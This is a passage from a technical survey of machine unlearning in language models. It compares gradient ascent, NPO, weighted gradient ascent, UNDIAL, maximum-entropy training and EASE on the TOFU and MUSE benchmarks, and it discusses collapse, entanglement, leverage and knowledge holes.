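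A short run of gradient ascent therefore does tolerable damage to a model with over a billion parameters, as long as it targets only a few dozen passages at a time and the model has memorised them. Distinctive text, such as a list of addresses, is safer to erase than prose. Developers should measure extraction before they start, since a passage that already scores like unseen text needs no updates. They should measure it again after every update, since a single step can overshoot and continuing well past the stopping point risks collapse. They should also track perplexity and the quality of generated text, because both can get worse while multiple-choice scores stay level.

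Even successful erasure gives limited privacy protection. Jang and colleagues tested only greedy continuations of the original passage, and they warn that real attacks may be more sophisticated. They also cite evidence from image models that removing one person's data can expose someone else's.

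## Erasing fictitious authors: why the model collapses

Jang and colleagues stopped gradient ascent after about a dozen updates. Experiments on TOFU, the dataset of invented authors, often run for up to ten passes through the forget set, or about 125 updates for the largest set. In a run that long, gradient ascent can make a seven-billion-parameter model produce gibberish, mainly because its loss has no minimum and so training never converges. Some remedies shrink the updates as the unwanted text becomes unlikely, and others train the model toward specific predictions.

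### The benchmark

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Because the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore retrain a model without those authors in one short run and use it for comparison. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

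Besides the forget set, the test questions cover the retained authors (400 questions), real authors (100) and general facts about the world (117), according to *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025). Each set yields three scores. Two are the probability of the correct answer and the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The third comes from the truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer.

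Maini and colleagues adjust all these probabilities for length. They reword the correct answer because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original wording. A ratio well below one means that the model still assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to incorrect ones.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores on the three sets other than the forget set, so a single very low score reduces it sharply. If eight scores are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71 but the harmonic mean is 0.08. A utility of zero therefore means that the model has lost at least one ability, but not necessarily all of them.

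Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one. The test measures the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of truth ratios on the forget set. Researchers usually count a p-value above 0.05 as success, since the test then finds no significant difference between the models. This threshold is easier to meet with fewer questions. The gap can reach about 0.30 before the p-value drops below 0.05 on the 1% forget set, which has 40 questions, but only about 0.10 on the 10% set, which has 400. Forget quality is therefore not comparable between the two sets.

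### What collapse looks like

Maini and colleagues tested gradient ascent and three other simple methods on Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. When the models had to forget 1% of the fictitious authors, they remained useful, but forget quality never exceeded 0.01. At 5% and 10%, some models reached high forget quality, but they were unusable by the time they did. Models could start producing gibberish after only two passes through the forget set, even when training also included retained data. One model, asked about an invented author's plans, replied, "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running..."

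The damage was again greater for material closer to the forget set. When Maini and colleagues combined gradient ascent on 5% of the fictitious authors with ordinary training on the rest, word overlap fell sharply for the retained authors, fell less for real authors, and hardly changed for world facts.

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced negative preference optimisation (NPO), tracked gradient ascent update by update on the 1% task. Forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell drastically, with or without ordinary training on the retain set. On the 5% and 10% tasks, forget quality never reached 0.05 before dropping to almost zero, and utility also fell quickly. The model seems to move towards the retrained model for a while and then past it. One would have to stop at the peak, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the peak comes, and finding it requires a retrained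 model.

In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026), gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B reduced utility from 0.58 to 0.48 with the 1% forget set, from 0.57 to 0.33 with the 5% set, and from 0.56 to zero with the 10% set. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) also found that forgetting the 1% set was fairly easy, while forgetting the larger sets was destructive. Replacing the ascent term with a different loss preserved most of the utility, which suggests that the ascent term caused the damage.

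Standard scores can miss the early stages of collapse. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) asked a damaged model where to find the Eiffel Tower. It correctly answered Paris, then repeated the word "work" over and over. Its word-overlap score was a perfect 1, because that score only measures whether the response contains the words of the correct answer.

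### A loss with no minimum

Gradient ascent minimises the log-probability of the unwanted answer, and a log-probability can fall without limit. The gradient also stays close to full strength once the answer is unlikely. In a linear classifier, the weights then keep moving in the same direction, and the distance they cover grows linearly with the number of steps.

Most of this movement has no useful effect. A token with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ is already absent from the model's answers, so lowering its probability to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ removes nothing more. In the linear classifier, however, this further reduction moves the weights about ten times as far as the reduction from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻¹⁰. In a language model, its other predictions depend on the same weights.

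Wang and colleagues measured when and where this harm occurs in a run of about 60 updates on the 5% set. Their gradient diagnostic, the G-effect, was most negative between updates 20 and 40, and the early layers of Llama-2-7B contributed much more to it than the middle and deep ones. Wang and colleagues interpret this as damage to general knowledge, which they believe the early layers hold.

### Negative preference optimisation

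NPO starts from the DPO loss and treats the text to be forgotten as a rejected response. There is no chosen response, so Zhang and colleagues delete that term. With r = log(π/π_ref), the change in the answer's log-probability since the start, this leaves

NPO loss = −(2/β) · log σ(−βr) = (2/β) · log(1 + exp(βr)).

As the answer's probability π approaches zero, so does the loss, which gives it the floor that gradient ascent lacks. Differentiating with respect to r gives 2exp(βr) / (1 + exp(βr)). Since exp(βr) is (π/π_ref)^β, the gradient of the NPO loss is

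W · ∇log π, where W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β).

Gradient ascent uses the gradient ∇log π alone, so NPO takes the same step multiplied by W. The unlikelihood penalty on a single token similarly changes the size of the ascent step but not its direction. W is one at the start, when π equals π_ref, and shrinks as π falls below π_ref. As β approaches zero, W stays close to one, so NPO approaches gradient ascent.

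The next table uses β = 0.1. The last two columns are calculated as if training were continuous and a full-strength step lowered the answer's log-probability by one.

| Fall in log-probability | W | Steps needed, gradient ascent | Steps needed, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 20 | 42 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 50 | 760 |
| 100 | 0.00009 | 100 | 110,000 |

These falls in log-probability are totals for a whole answer. In an answer of 50 tokens, a fall of 20 averages 0.4 per token, which lowers a typical token's probability from 0.95 to 0.64. A fall of 100 lowers it to 0.13. The brake therefore comes on while many tokens are still fairly likely, and it comes on sooner for long answers.

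Zhang and colleagues also prove that NPO drifts more slowly, in a simple setting. They consider logistic regression with two classes and n examples to forget, and they measure drift as the change in the model's logits on those examples. After t steps with learning rate η, the drift is, up to constants,

- ηt / √n for gradient ascent
- √n · log(1 + ηt/n) for NPO.

The proof assumes that there are no more examples than input dimensions and that the inputs are linearly independent. The inputs and starting weights must have bounded size, and for NPO the learning rate must be at most one. Any two inputs must also be almost at right angles, with an inner product of at most a constant divided by n.

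That last condition limits how far the theorem applies to language models. Answers about invented authors share most of their wording, so their gradients overlap, and this overlap also spreads damage to other text. The theorem does not cover retained examples. Even in the setting it does cover, the model never stops drifting under NPO, because logarithmic growth has no limit.

### How well it works

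Zhang and colleagues first tested NPO on a synthetic classification task with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. Gradient ascent and NPO both came close to the retrained model on the forget examples within 1,200 steps. Gradient ascent then diverged on the retained examples, while NPO with a retain loss (ordinary training on the retain set) levelled off.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, averaging five runs and scoring each method at the pass where its forget quality peaked. With a 5% forget set, only versions of NPO exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss exceeded 0.05 while keeping most of its utility, and at 20% and 30% it was the only method to exceed 0.05 at all. At 50%, its forget quality was about 0.001 when the two losses had equal weight. Giving the retain loss a weight of five raised forget quality above 0.05, with utility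 above 0.55. A weight of 12 achieved the same at 90%. For these larger forget sets, however, they computed forget quality from the questions in the standard 10% set only.

The retain loss protected utility, and at 10%, raising its weight from zero to two also improved forget quality. A weight of five lowered forget quality again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The resulting model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, as a retrained model does.

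Later comparisons are less favourable to NPO. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that NPO reduced model utility by 17% on average across the three standard tasks. Cong and colleagues report the following results for Llama-2-7B, with forget quality first and utility second.

| Training | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00, 0.59 | 1.00, 0.58 | 1.00, 0.57 |
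| Gradient ascent | 0.40, 0.48 | 0.05, 0.33 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.76, 0.46 | 0.73, 0.45 | 0.68, 0.43 |
| NPO | 0.66, 0.49 | 0.68, 0.17 | 0.09, 0.23 |

Here, gradient ascent with a retain loss clearly beat NPO at 5% and 10%, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues found. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, NPO did better at 10%, scoring 0.56 and 0.54 against 0.45 and 0.47 for gradient ascent with a retain loss. Which method does better seems to depend as much on the model and settings as on the loss.

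### Why slower forgetting is not enough

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *UNDIAL* that NPO only delays the collapse because, like gradient ascent, it has no target to converge to. They trained models on the news articles in the MUSE benchmark and measured how far the predictions were from those of reference models. Under NPO, the distance on the forget set barely changed at first, then fell briefly, and then rose sharply. A developer would have to stop training during the short period when the distance was low.

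NPO's brake also fails when deletion requests arrive one after another. Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a model forget TOFU authors in ten successive requests of 1% each. Under NPO, utility fell to nearly zero within a few requests, although it had not collapsed when the model forgot 5% or 10% at once. For each new request, NPO uses the current model as the reference, so W returns to one and training starts again at full strength. Using the original model as the reference for every request stabilised utility, but the developer must then store a model that still contains everything people asked to delete.

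Stopping the updates at the right time still doesn't determine what the model should answer instead. W scales each answer's update without changing its direction, so the probability taken from that answer moves to the same outputs as it would under the ascent step. After NPO with a retain loss on the 5% task, one model's answer credited a retained author with five published novels instead of nine, then listed some of the titles twice.

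### Weighting each token

Wang and colleagues attribute the excessive updates in gradient ascent to the factor 1/p in the identity ∇log p = (1/p) · ∇p. This factor, which they call inverse confidence, grows as a token becomes less likely. Their weighted gradient ascent counteracts it by multiplying each token's loss by p^α.

In a softmax, ∇p contains a factor p that cancels the factor 1/p, so the push on the logits does not explode. The push is the usual 1 − p, which does not fade as p falls. With the weight held constant within each step, weighted gradient ascent changes the push to p^α · (1 − p). For α = 7, the setting for the 10% task, the push is 0.048 at p = 0.9, 0.004 at p = 0.5, and below one ten-millionth at p = 0.1. A token that has become unlikely is then barely trained further, whatever happens to the rest of the answer.

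Wang and colleagues also found that NPO tends to give large weights to answers whose suppression does little harm elsewhere. This is desirable, but suppressing those answers also contributes less to forgetting. Some answers whose suppression does a lot of harm still receive moderate weights. Applying the NPO weight to each token separately worked better.

The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B at 10%. Every method had an extra term that keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. Extraction strength measures how much of a text the model still holds. The last column is the natural logarithm of forget quality, so the usual threshold of 0.05 appears there as −3.0.

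| Method | Model utility | Extraction strength, retained text | Extraction strength, forgotten text | Log of forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.83 | −44.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −20.9 |
| NPO | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −12.2 |
| NPO by token | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.02 | −13.5 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.03 | −24.9 |

Weighted gradient ascent kept far more of the retained text than NPO and erased more of the forgotten text. The model's utility was almost unchanged, but extraction strength on the retained text still fell by a fifth. In the 5% setting, extraction strength on the retained text fell further, from 0.83 to 0.47, but utility was slightly higher than the original model's, so measuring only utility would have missed the loss.

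No method in the table passes the test of resembling a retrained model, and weighted gradient ascent is further from passing than NPO. Wang and colleagues have a different goal, which is to erase as much as possible, and they acknowledge that the disagreement between the measures needs more study. They still recommend extra training on retained data, because all their objectives did some harm without it.

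### Lowering one logit by a fixed amount

UNDIAL, a method by Dong and colleagues, uses ordinary gradient descent to train the model towards a target distribution. At each position of the unwanted text, it computes the target by subtracting a constant γ from the original model's logit for the actual next token, then applying the softmax to all the logits. The push on the logits is the difference between the target and the model's current prediction, so it vanishes when the two agree.

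The target is a softened form of the renormalised distribution. The unwanted token's probability becomes

p · exp(−γ) / (1 − p + p · exp(−γ)).

If a model gives a memorised token a probability of 0.99, γ = 3 lowers that probability only to 0.83, so the token remains the top choice. With γ = 10, the probability falls to 0.0045. Thoroughly memorised text therefore needs a large γ. Raising γ beyond 10 changes little, because the target is already close to the renormalised distribution.

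Dong and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, using passages from the same extraction challenge that Jang and colleagues used. They measured extraction with sequences of three tokens. MAUVE compares the model's continuations with human text, and higher scores are better. Perplexity and repetition are also measured on the continuations.

| Training | Extraction | MAUVE | Perplexity | Repetition | Benchmark accuracy |
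|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0.72 | 17 | 0.04 | 50.3% |
| Gradient ascent, moderate | 0.092 | 0.12 | 10 | 0.16 | 48.9% |
| Gradient ascent, strong | 0.000 | 0.00 | 3 | 0.99 | 40.4% |
| NPO, moderate | 0.114 | 0.69 | 27 | 0.08 | 51.5% |
| NPO, strong | 0.038 | 0.03 | 18 | 0.14 | 42.1% |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.67 | 33 | 0.01 | 50.0% |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.45 | 66 | 0.01 | 49.9% |
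| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.44 | 65 | 0.01 | 49.8% |

Strong gradient ascent has the lowest perplexity because endless repetition is easy to predict. NPO and UNDIAL perform about equally well at moderate strength. With stronger forgetting, NPO's text becomes incoherent, while UNDIAL's gets worse but remains usable. As expected from the formula, results change little between γ = 10 and γ = 30.

UNDIAL also kept accuracy on questions about retained news above 0.4 through a series of deletion requests on MUSE, while accuracy under gradient ascent and NPO dropped close to zero. It used no retained data. But in the table, MAUVE is down by more than a third and perplexity is almost four times its original value. Training toward a fixed target at each position of the forget set does not control how the shared weights affect predictions on other text. Restricting the training to nouns or named entities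 improved the balance between forgetting and text quality.

Like the renormalised distribution, the target promotes the runner-up, which may be a synonym that reveals the same fact.

### Removing every preference

Yuan, Pang and colleagues avoid promoting the runner-up by training for maximum entropy, which means making every token in the vocabulary equally likely. For a vocabulary of K tokens the loss at each position is

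KL(p ‖ uniform) = log K − entropy of p,

which reaches its minimum of zero when every token has probability 1/K. They apply it to the questions as well as the answers and add ordinary training on the retain set.

They chose this target partly to avoid imitating the retrained model, which makes things up. GPT-4o judged 74% of a retrained model's answers about the forgotten TOFU authors to be hallucinations. For example, one author's father was a civil engineer, but the model described him as a renowned makeup artist when asked about the author's parents. Someone who has asked for deletion might have to reveal the truth to correct such claims.

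In a more realistic test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to forget 20 real people about whom it could already answer questions accurately. Utility was measured on questions about other real people, and forget efficacy is one minus the average score on questions about the forgotten people. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. All four trained models in the table were also trained on a second group of people to be remembered.

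| Training | Utility | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.30 | 51% | 76% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.90 | 7% | 27% |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0% | 69% |
| Maximum entropy | 0.49 | 0.93 | 49% | 70% |
| "I don't know" answers | 0.00 | 0.82 | 25% | 75% |

Maximum entropy damaged utility and factual recall the least and made the model forget the most. It also continued to work well on TOFU when removal requests came one after another, even after 90% of the authors had been removed. But its uniform target trains the model to produce gibberish about the forgotten people, and the forgetting score does not penalise this. A model that had never seen a particular phone number would still guess digits rather than random tokens. Broken text in reply to a person's name can also reveal that someone had information about them removed.

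Training the model to reply "I don't know" avoids gibberish, but here the model also refused questions about everyone else, and utility dropped to zero. Yuan, Pang and colleagues add a loss that, on retained questions, makes a refusal less likely relative to the correct answer. This raised utility to 0.53, although the TriviaQA score remained at 34%. On TOFU, utility still fell to nearly zero when the model was trained to forget 90% of the authors and few retained examples were left. The drop came mainly from worse results on real authors and world facts, and adding examples from an unrelated dataset largely prevented it.

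### Predicting what the retained data supports

Cong and colleagues object to training the model toward any fixed target. A uniform distribution is correct only if a model retrained without the forget set would have produced one, and a refusal is correct only if that model would have refused. The retained data also supports some answers in the forget set, and the model should keep those.

They prove a lower bound on the error, measured as the total variation distance between the unlearned model and the retrained one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any set of answers. Suppose the retrained model would give a set of answers a total probability of ρ, and training pushes that total down to α or less. The distance is then at least ρ − α. If ρ is 0.30 and α is 0.05, the distance is at least 0.25, however well the rest of the training goes.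 Suppressing only the exact wording makes this error smaller, but the model can still produce paraphrases.

In principle, one could subtract from the original model's log-probabilities exactly what the forget set had added. That difference is unknown without retraining, so their method, EASE, estimates it with two small assistant models. The deletion assistant learns the forget set together with the retained examples most similar to it. The compensation assistant learns only those similar retained examples. Each also trains towards uniform predictions on the data it should not represent. When the combined system generates text, the logits are

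original − β₁ · deletion assistant + β₂ · compensation assistant,

where β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. Training involves no gradient ascent and leaves the original weights untouched, so this kind of collapse cannot occur.

On Llama-2-7B, EASE reached a forget quality of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.65 on the 1%, 5% and 10% tasks, with a utility of 0.64 on all three. The retrained models' utility was only 0.57 to 0.59, so EASE does not match them exactly. On the 5% task, EASE's distribution of truth ratios diverged from the retrained model's by 0.016, compared with 0.050 for an earlier method based on logit differences, but the confidence intervals overlap. On MUSE news articles, EASE scored 49.9 on retained knowledge, below the original model's 55.5 and the retrained model's 56.0.

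The correction happens during generation, so the original model keeps all its knowledge, and anyone with access to the weights can leave the correction out. Yuan, Pang and colleagues consider methods of this kind a continuing privacy risk. EASE also depends on choosing the right retained examples. When Cong and colleagues picked 40 of them at random instead of by similarity to the forget set, utility on the 5% task fell from 0.63 to 0.15.

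## Erasing biology, and which other knowledge goes with it

GPT-4 invented the TOFU authors, so little else in a model depends on knowing about them. Real subjects are harder to separate from other knowledge. A model that must forget biology should still answer questions about medicine, farming and soil chemistry, and it may use the same words and internal features for all of them. Entanglement is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share representations or weights. Interpretability researchers have long suspected that it makes collateral damage worse, but earlier studies tested this only indirectly, by varying the data or the unlearning method while keeping the model fixed. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, September 2026) varied the model instead.

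### Six models, each separating biology to a different degree

Wybitul and colleagues trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. The forget set was the biology articles, which make up about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment counted as adjacent subjects, and all other articles formed the retain set.

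To separate biology from the rest, they used selective gradient masking, a training method that directs what a model learns about one subject into a small group of weights. In each of the 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Training then handles three kinds of text differently:

- A biology article updates only the reserved weights.
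- For a random tenth of the other articles, training switches off the reserved part, so the rest of the network has to manage without it.
- The remaining articles update all the weights as usual.

Each model was trained this way for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of its steps, with ordinary training before that. The original version of the method ends by disabling the reserved weights, which removes the knowledge directly. Wybitul and colleagues kept those weights because they only wanted models with different degrees of separation.

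They measured the separation by running test articles through each model and averaging the final layer's hidden states over each text. Each text became a point, and each group of subjects formed a cloud of points. One measure compared the spread within two clouds to the distance between them, and two others measured how much the distributions differed. By all three measures, biology moved away from the retained subjects as masked training increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the models fall into two groups of three.

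Biology also separated from the adjacent subjects, about two thirds as much as from the retained subjects. The distance between the adjacent and retained subjects should have stayed constant, but it grew by a quarter to a third as much as the distance between biology and the retained subjects. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the adjacent articles contain some unlabelled biology, and that masked training therefore changed how the models represent those articles too.

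They then erased biology from each model with three methods. The first, weighted gradient ascent, is the only one that uses negative updates. They combined it with ordinary training on the retain set and set its exponent to only 0.1, so its updates weakened very little as tokens became unlikely. The second, weight divergence regularisation, trains on the retain set while moving the weights as far as possible from their starting values. The third, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes one layer's hidden states for biology texts in random directions and holds those for retained texts in place.

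The table compares the models when their loss on biology had risen by 0.4, a 49% increase in perplexity. Damage is how much each model's loss on the other subjects had risen from its starting level.

| Unlearning method | Damage to retained subjects in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated models | Damage to adjacent subjects, same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times | about 4 times |
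| Weight divergence regularisation | about 1.3 times | higher, but within the margin of error |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear difference |

The result is clearest for weighted gradient ascent, where the six models split into the same two groups as in the measurements of separation. For weight divergence regularisation, the margins of error overlap. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retained subjects as weight divergence regularisation did, so a fourfold difference under RMU is small in absolute terms. One RMU result was also out of order, since the model with 20% masked training did about as well as the most separated ones. The methods damaged adjacent subjects more than retained ones because adjacent subjects are closer to biology and none of the methods trained on them.

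The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the change in training may have altered other properties of the models. Localisation is an obvious candidate, because masked training also concentrates biology in a few weights, which may in itself make the knowledge easier to remove. The experiment also used only one trained model for each level of separation, and the five repeats of each run varied only the unlearning. But the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the differences in damage come from the models.

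Image generators show a similar relationship when the model stays fixed and the erased concept varies. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much a concept's region in the model's internal activations overlaps with those of related concepts. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the overlap was 0.81 for "horse", whose neighbours include donkeys and foals. After an aggressive method called STEREO erased "horse", the model scored only 14.7 out of 100 for producing those neighbours on request. The score was 1.8 after erasing "dog", with an overlap of 0.89, and 32.0 after erasing "castle", with an overlap of 0.27. So even when the concept was fairly isolated, this method also erased most of its neighbours. Gentler methods preserved the neighbours better but left more of the concept behind. For example, the model might still produce horses when a prompt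 mentioned a jockey at a racetrack. Averaged over five concepts, none of 13 methods both suppressed the concept in over 90% of direct requests and kept a neighbour score above 80.

### One erased example in linear regression

Linear regression with a single erased example is enough to explain why damage clusters near the forgotten material. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* analyses this case. A linear model predicts a number from a list of features x by taking the inner product x · θ with its weights θ. If e is the prediction error and the loss is ½e², the gradient with respect to the weights is e · x. A gradient ascent step adds ηe · x to the weights, which changes the error on the erased example to

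e · (1 + η|x|²),

where |x| is the length of x. (The paper leaves out the factor of ½, so its formula has 2η in place of η.)

The same step changes the prediction for another input q by ηe(q · x). Over a whole run, the total change in the prediction for q is therefore the total change for x multiplied by the overlap (q · x)/|x|². Predictions for inputs at right angles to x do not change.

Suppose η|x|² = 0.1 and the error starts at 0.1. After 50 steps, the error grows to 0.1 × 1.1⁵⁰, or about 11.7. The prediction for an input with an overlap of 0.8 shifts by about 9.3, and the prediction for one with an overlap of 0.05 shifts by about 0.6. The second shift is much smaller, but it is still almost six times the original error on the erased example.

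The paper compares the result with a retrained model and proves that, with enough data, the average excess squared error on a retained example is proportional to the square of its inner product with x. The input whose inner product with x is 0.8 therefore has 256 times the excess error of the one whose inner product is 0.05.

Language models use cross-entropy, which diverges more slowly than squared loss. The gradient of squared loss grows with the error, so the error compounds, while the cross-entropy gradient on the unwanted token's logit never exceeds one in size. With frozen features and the same step size of 0.1, 50 steps lower that logit by at most 5. The damage is still distributed in the same way, because the logits for each other input shift in proportion to its overlap with the input being trained against. When the features can also change, the relevant overlap is the dot product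 of the gradients rather than the inner product of the features.

The same clustering appeared in the paper's tests on image classifiers. When a network had to forget the handwritten digit 9, the digits it represented most like a 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining. In a larger test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, a network had to forget half of its couch pictures.

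| Training | All retained pictures | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches | All new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 99.9% | 99.7% | 47.4% | 49.6% | 72.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 53.4% | 43.0% | 70.8% |

The retrained model still recognised almost half of the deleted couches because it had learned from the retained ones. Compared with retraining, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points across all retained pictures, but by 33 points on the retained couches. The model trained with gradient ascent recognised a slightly smaller share of the retained couches than of the deleted ones.

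Adding ordinary training on the retain set doesn't fully solve this. The paper analyses a related method, which trains on random labels for the forget set, using logistic regression. It proves that retain training can restore agreement with the retrained model on every retained example. Even then, predictions for new inputs that overlap with the forgotten ones can be wrong. The paper's remedy is to give the deleted examples more realistic targets. A small "teacher" network trains only on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones, and the main model learns to match the teacher's predictions for the deleted pictures. When the teacher trained on randomly chosen retained pictures instead, accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20%, compared with 47% for the retrained model.

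### Leverage

The one-point example contains no retained data. If the training objective also includes a retain loss, that loss resists some changes to the weights more than others. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) studies this effect in linear regression. The model minimises the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss, and the paper works out how far its outputs end up from the retrained model's.

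The answer depends on two tables of numbers, which they call leverage matrices. Each entry is an adjusted inner product between two examples, which gives less weight to directions that the retained data determine firmly. Forget self-leverage, K_ff, compares the forgotten examples with themselves and with one another. It is large when they are unusual given the retained data. Retain cross-leverage, K_rf, compares retained examples with forgotten ones and measures how much of a change aimed at the forget set carries over to retained outputs. With n training examples in total, the difference from the retrained model's outputs on the retain set is

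(ρ/n) · K_rf · (I − (ρ/n) · K_ff)⁻¹ · e,

where I is the identity matrix and e lists the retrained model's errors on the forget set.

With a single forgotten example, K_ff is a number, and the inverse becomes 1/(1 − s), where s = ρK_ff/n. This factor is 2 at s = 0.5 and 10 at s = 0.9. Once s reaches one, the objective has no stable minimum. A moderate increase in the weight on forgetting can therefore turn limited damage into divergence. The formula also implies that even a stable run generally does not reproduce the retrained model, unless ρ is zero or the retrained model makes no errors on the forget set.

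The paper's title refers to the finding that models with equal losses can behave differently. In tests on handwritten digits, four gradient-based methods each erased one digit completely. Their average losses on that digit were almost the same (4.37 to 4.40), so a developer who compared only forget losses would have considered them equally good. But the typical difference between their logits and the retrained model's ranged from 0.009 to 0.509. The smallest difference belonged to SimNPO, a variant of NPO without a reference model. Its weights had become so small that the forget term had almost no effect, leaving little more than ordinary training on the retain set. The largest belonged to a method that removes from each forgetting update the part aligned with the retain gradients.

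For neural networks, the formula is an approximation that holds near the retrained model. When Zhao and colleagues kept ρ small, the correlations between predicted and actual changes in retained outputs were 0.72 to 0.97 for three methods that include a retain loss. For pure gradient ascent, the correlations were between −0.11 and 0.29, because nothing keeps the model close enough to the retrained model for the approximation to hold.

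They also computed simplified leverage scores for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU before any unlearning. The scores partly predicted which retained examples would change most, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49, but not how large the changes would be. Simpler signals, such as each example's loss, worked about as well.

### Knowledge holes

The couch pictures show how an average over many classes can hide damage to one. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for similar gaps in language models in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer is not in the forget set.

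The researchers tested RMU on forgetting biology texts, and three methods based on negative updates on forgetting harmful answers about topics such as drugs and weapons. To look for damage near the forgotten material, they had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. To look further away, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions, rewarding it most when a valid question got a gibberish answer and adding a bonus for varied questions. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or unintelligible answer.

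The table shows the share of answers that scored 1 after unlearning, alongside results on two common benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and MT-Bench grades written answers out of 10. Before unlearning, no answer to a keyword question scored 1, and at most 1% of answers to the searched questions did.

| Method | Keyword questions | Searched questions | MMLU, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after |
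|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training and random answers | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% | 6.7, 5.1 |
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original model on the retain set | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% | 6.7, 5.5 |
| NPO with retain training | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% | 6.7, 6.0 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% | 7.3, 7.0 |

The search kept only questions that had already produced the worst answers, so the failure rates for searched questions do not measure how often ordinary users would see a bad answer. RMU's 98.7% is 74 of 75 questions. In response to one of them, the RMU model could not coherently explain how virology relates to fields such as molecular biology and medicine. The keyword questions are better evidence, since nobody selected them by testing the unlearned models. Between about a third and three quarters of the answers to these questions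 got the lowest score, while MMLU scores fell by at most 2.3 points.

MT-Bench scores did show some of the damage, especially for the three methods based on negative updates. Unlike MMLU, MT-Bench requires the model to write an answer, as did the dialogue tasks in the experiments by Jang and colleagues. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose for the same three methods, probably because their retain set included its questions.

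The holes were hard to repair. Ko and colleagues took the model in the first row and fine-tuned it on the questions they had found. It again answered the keyword questions well but gave harmful answers to 10% or 90% of the forgotten prompts, depending on the training loss. A new search still found holes in both versions. They then added the discovered questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the original model. This kept harmful answers at zero, but the share of keyword questions scoring 1 went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6% over three rounds. Each round of searching also found new questions, at least 87% of which scored 1, so protecting the examples already found evidently does not protect others nearby.

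### Predicting the damage before unlearning

Su and colleagues, whose *PreUnlearn* builds on the knowledge-hole study, tried to predict damage before any unlearning takes place. A developer could then choose a safer forget set or add retained examples where the risk is highest. For each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set, they predicted a leakage ratio:

log(rise in perplexity on the evaluation set) / log(rise in perplexity on the forget set),

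where each rise is perplexity after unlearning divided by perplexity before. The ratio is zero if the evaluation set is unaffected and one if it suffers as much as the forget set. Their average results for gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B correspond to ratios of about 0.81 for related passages and 0.54 for unrelated ones.

Their predictors used 80 features of the texts, such as length, vocabulary and similarity of meaning, but no gradients or results from the unlearned model. The most informative feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). Damage was smaller when the sets were further apart. It tended to be greater when the forget texts were longer or resembled one another.

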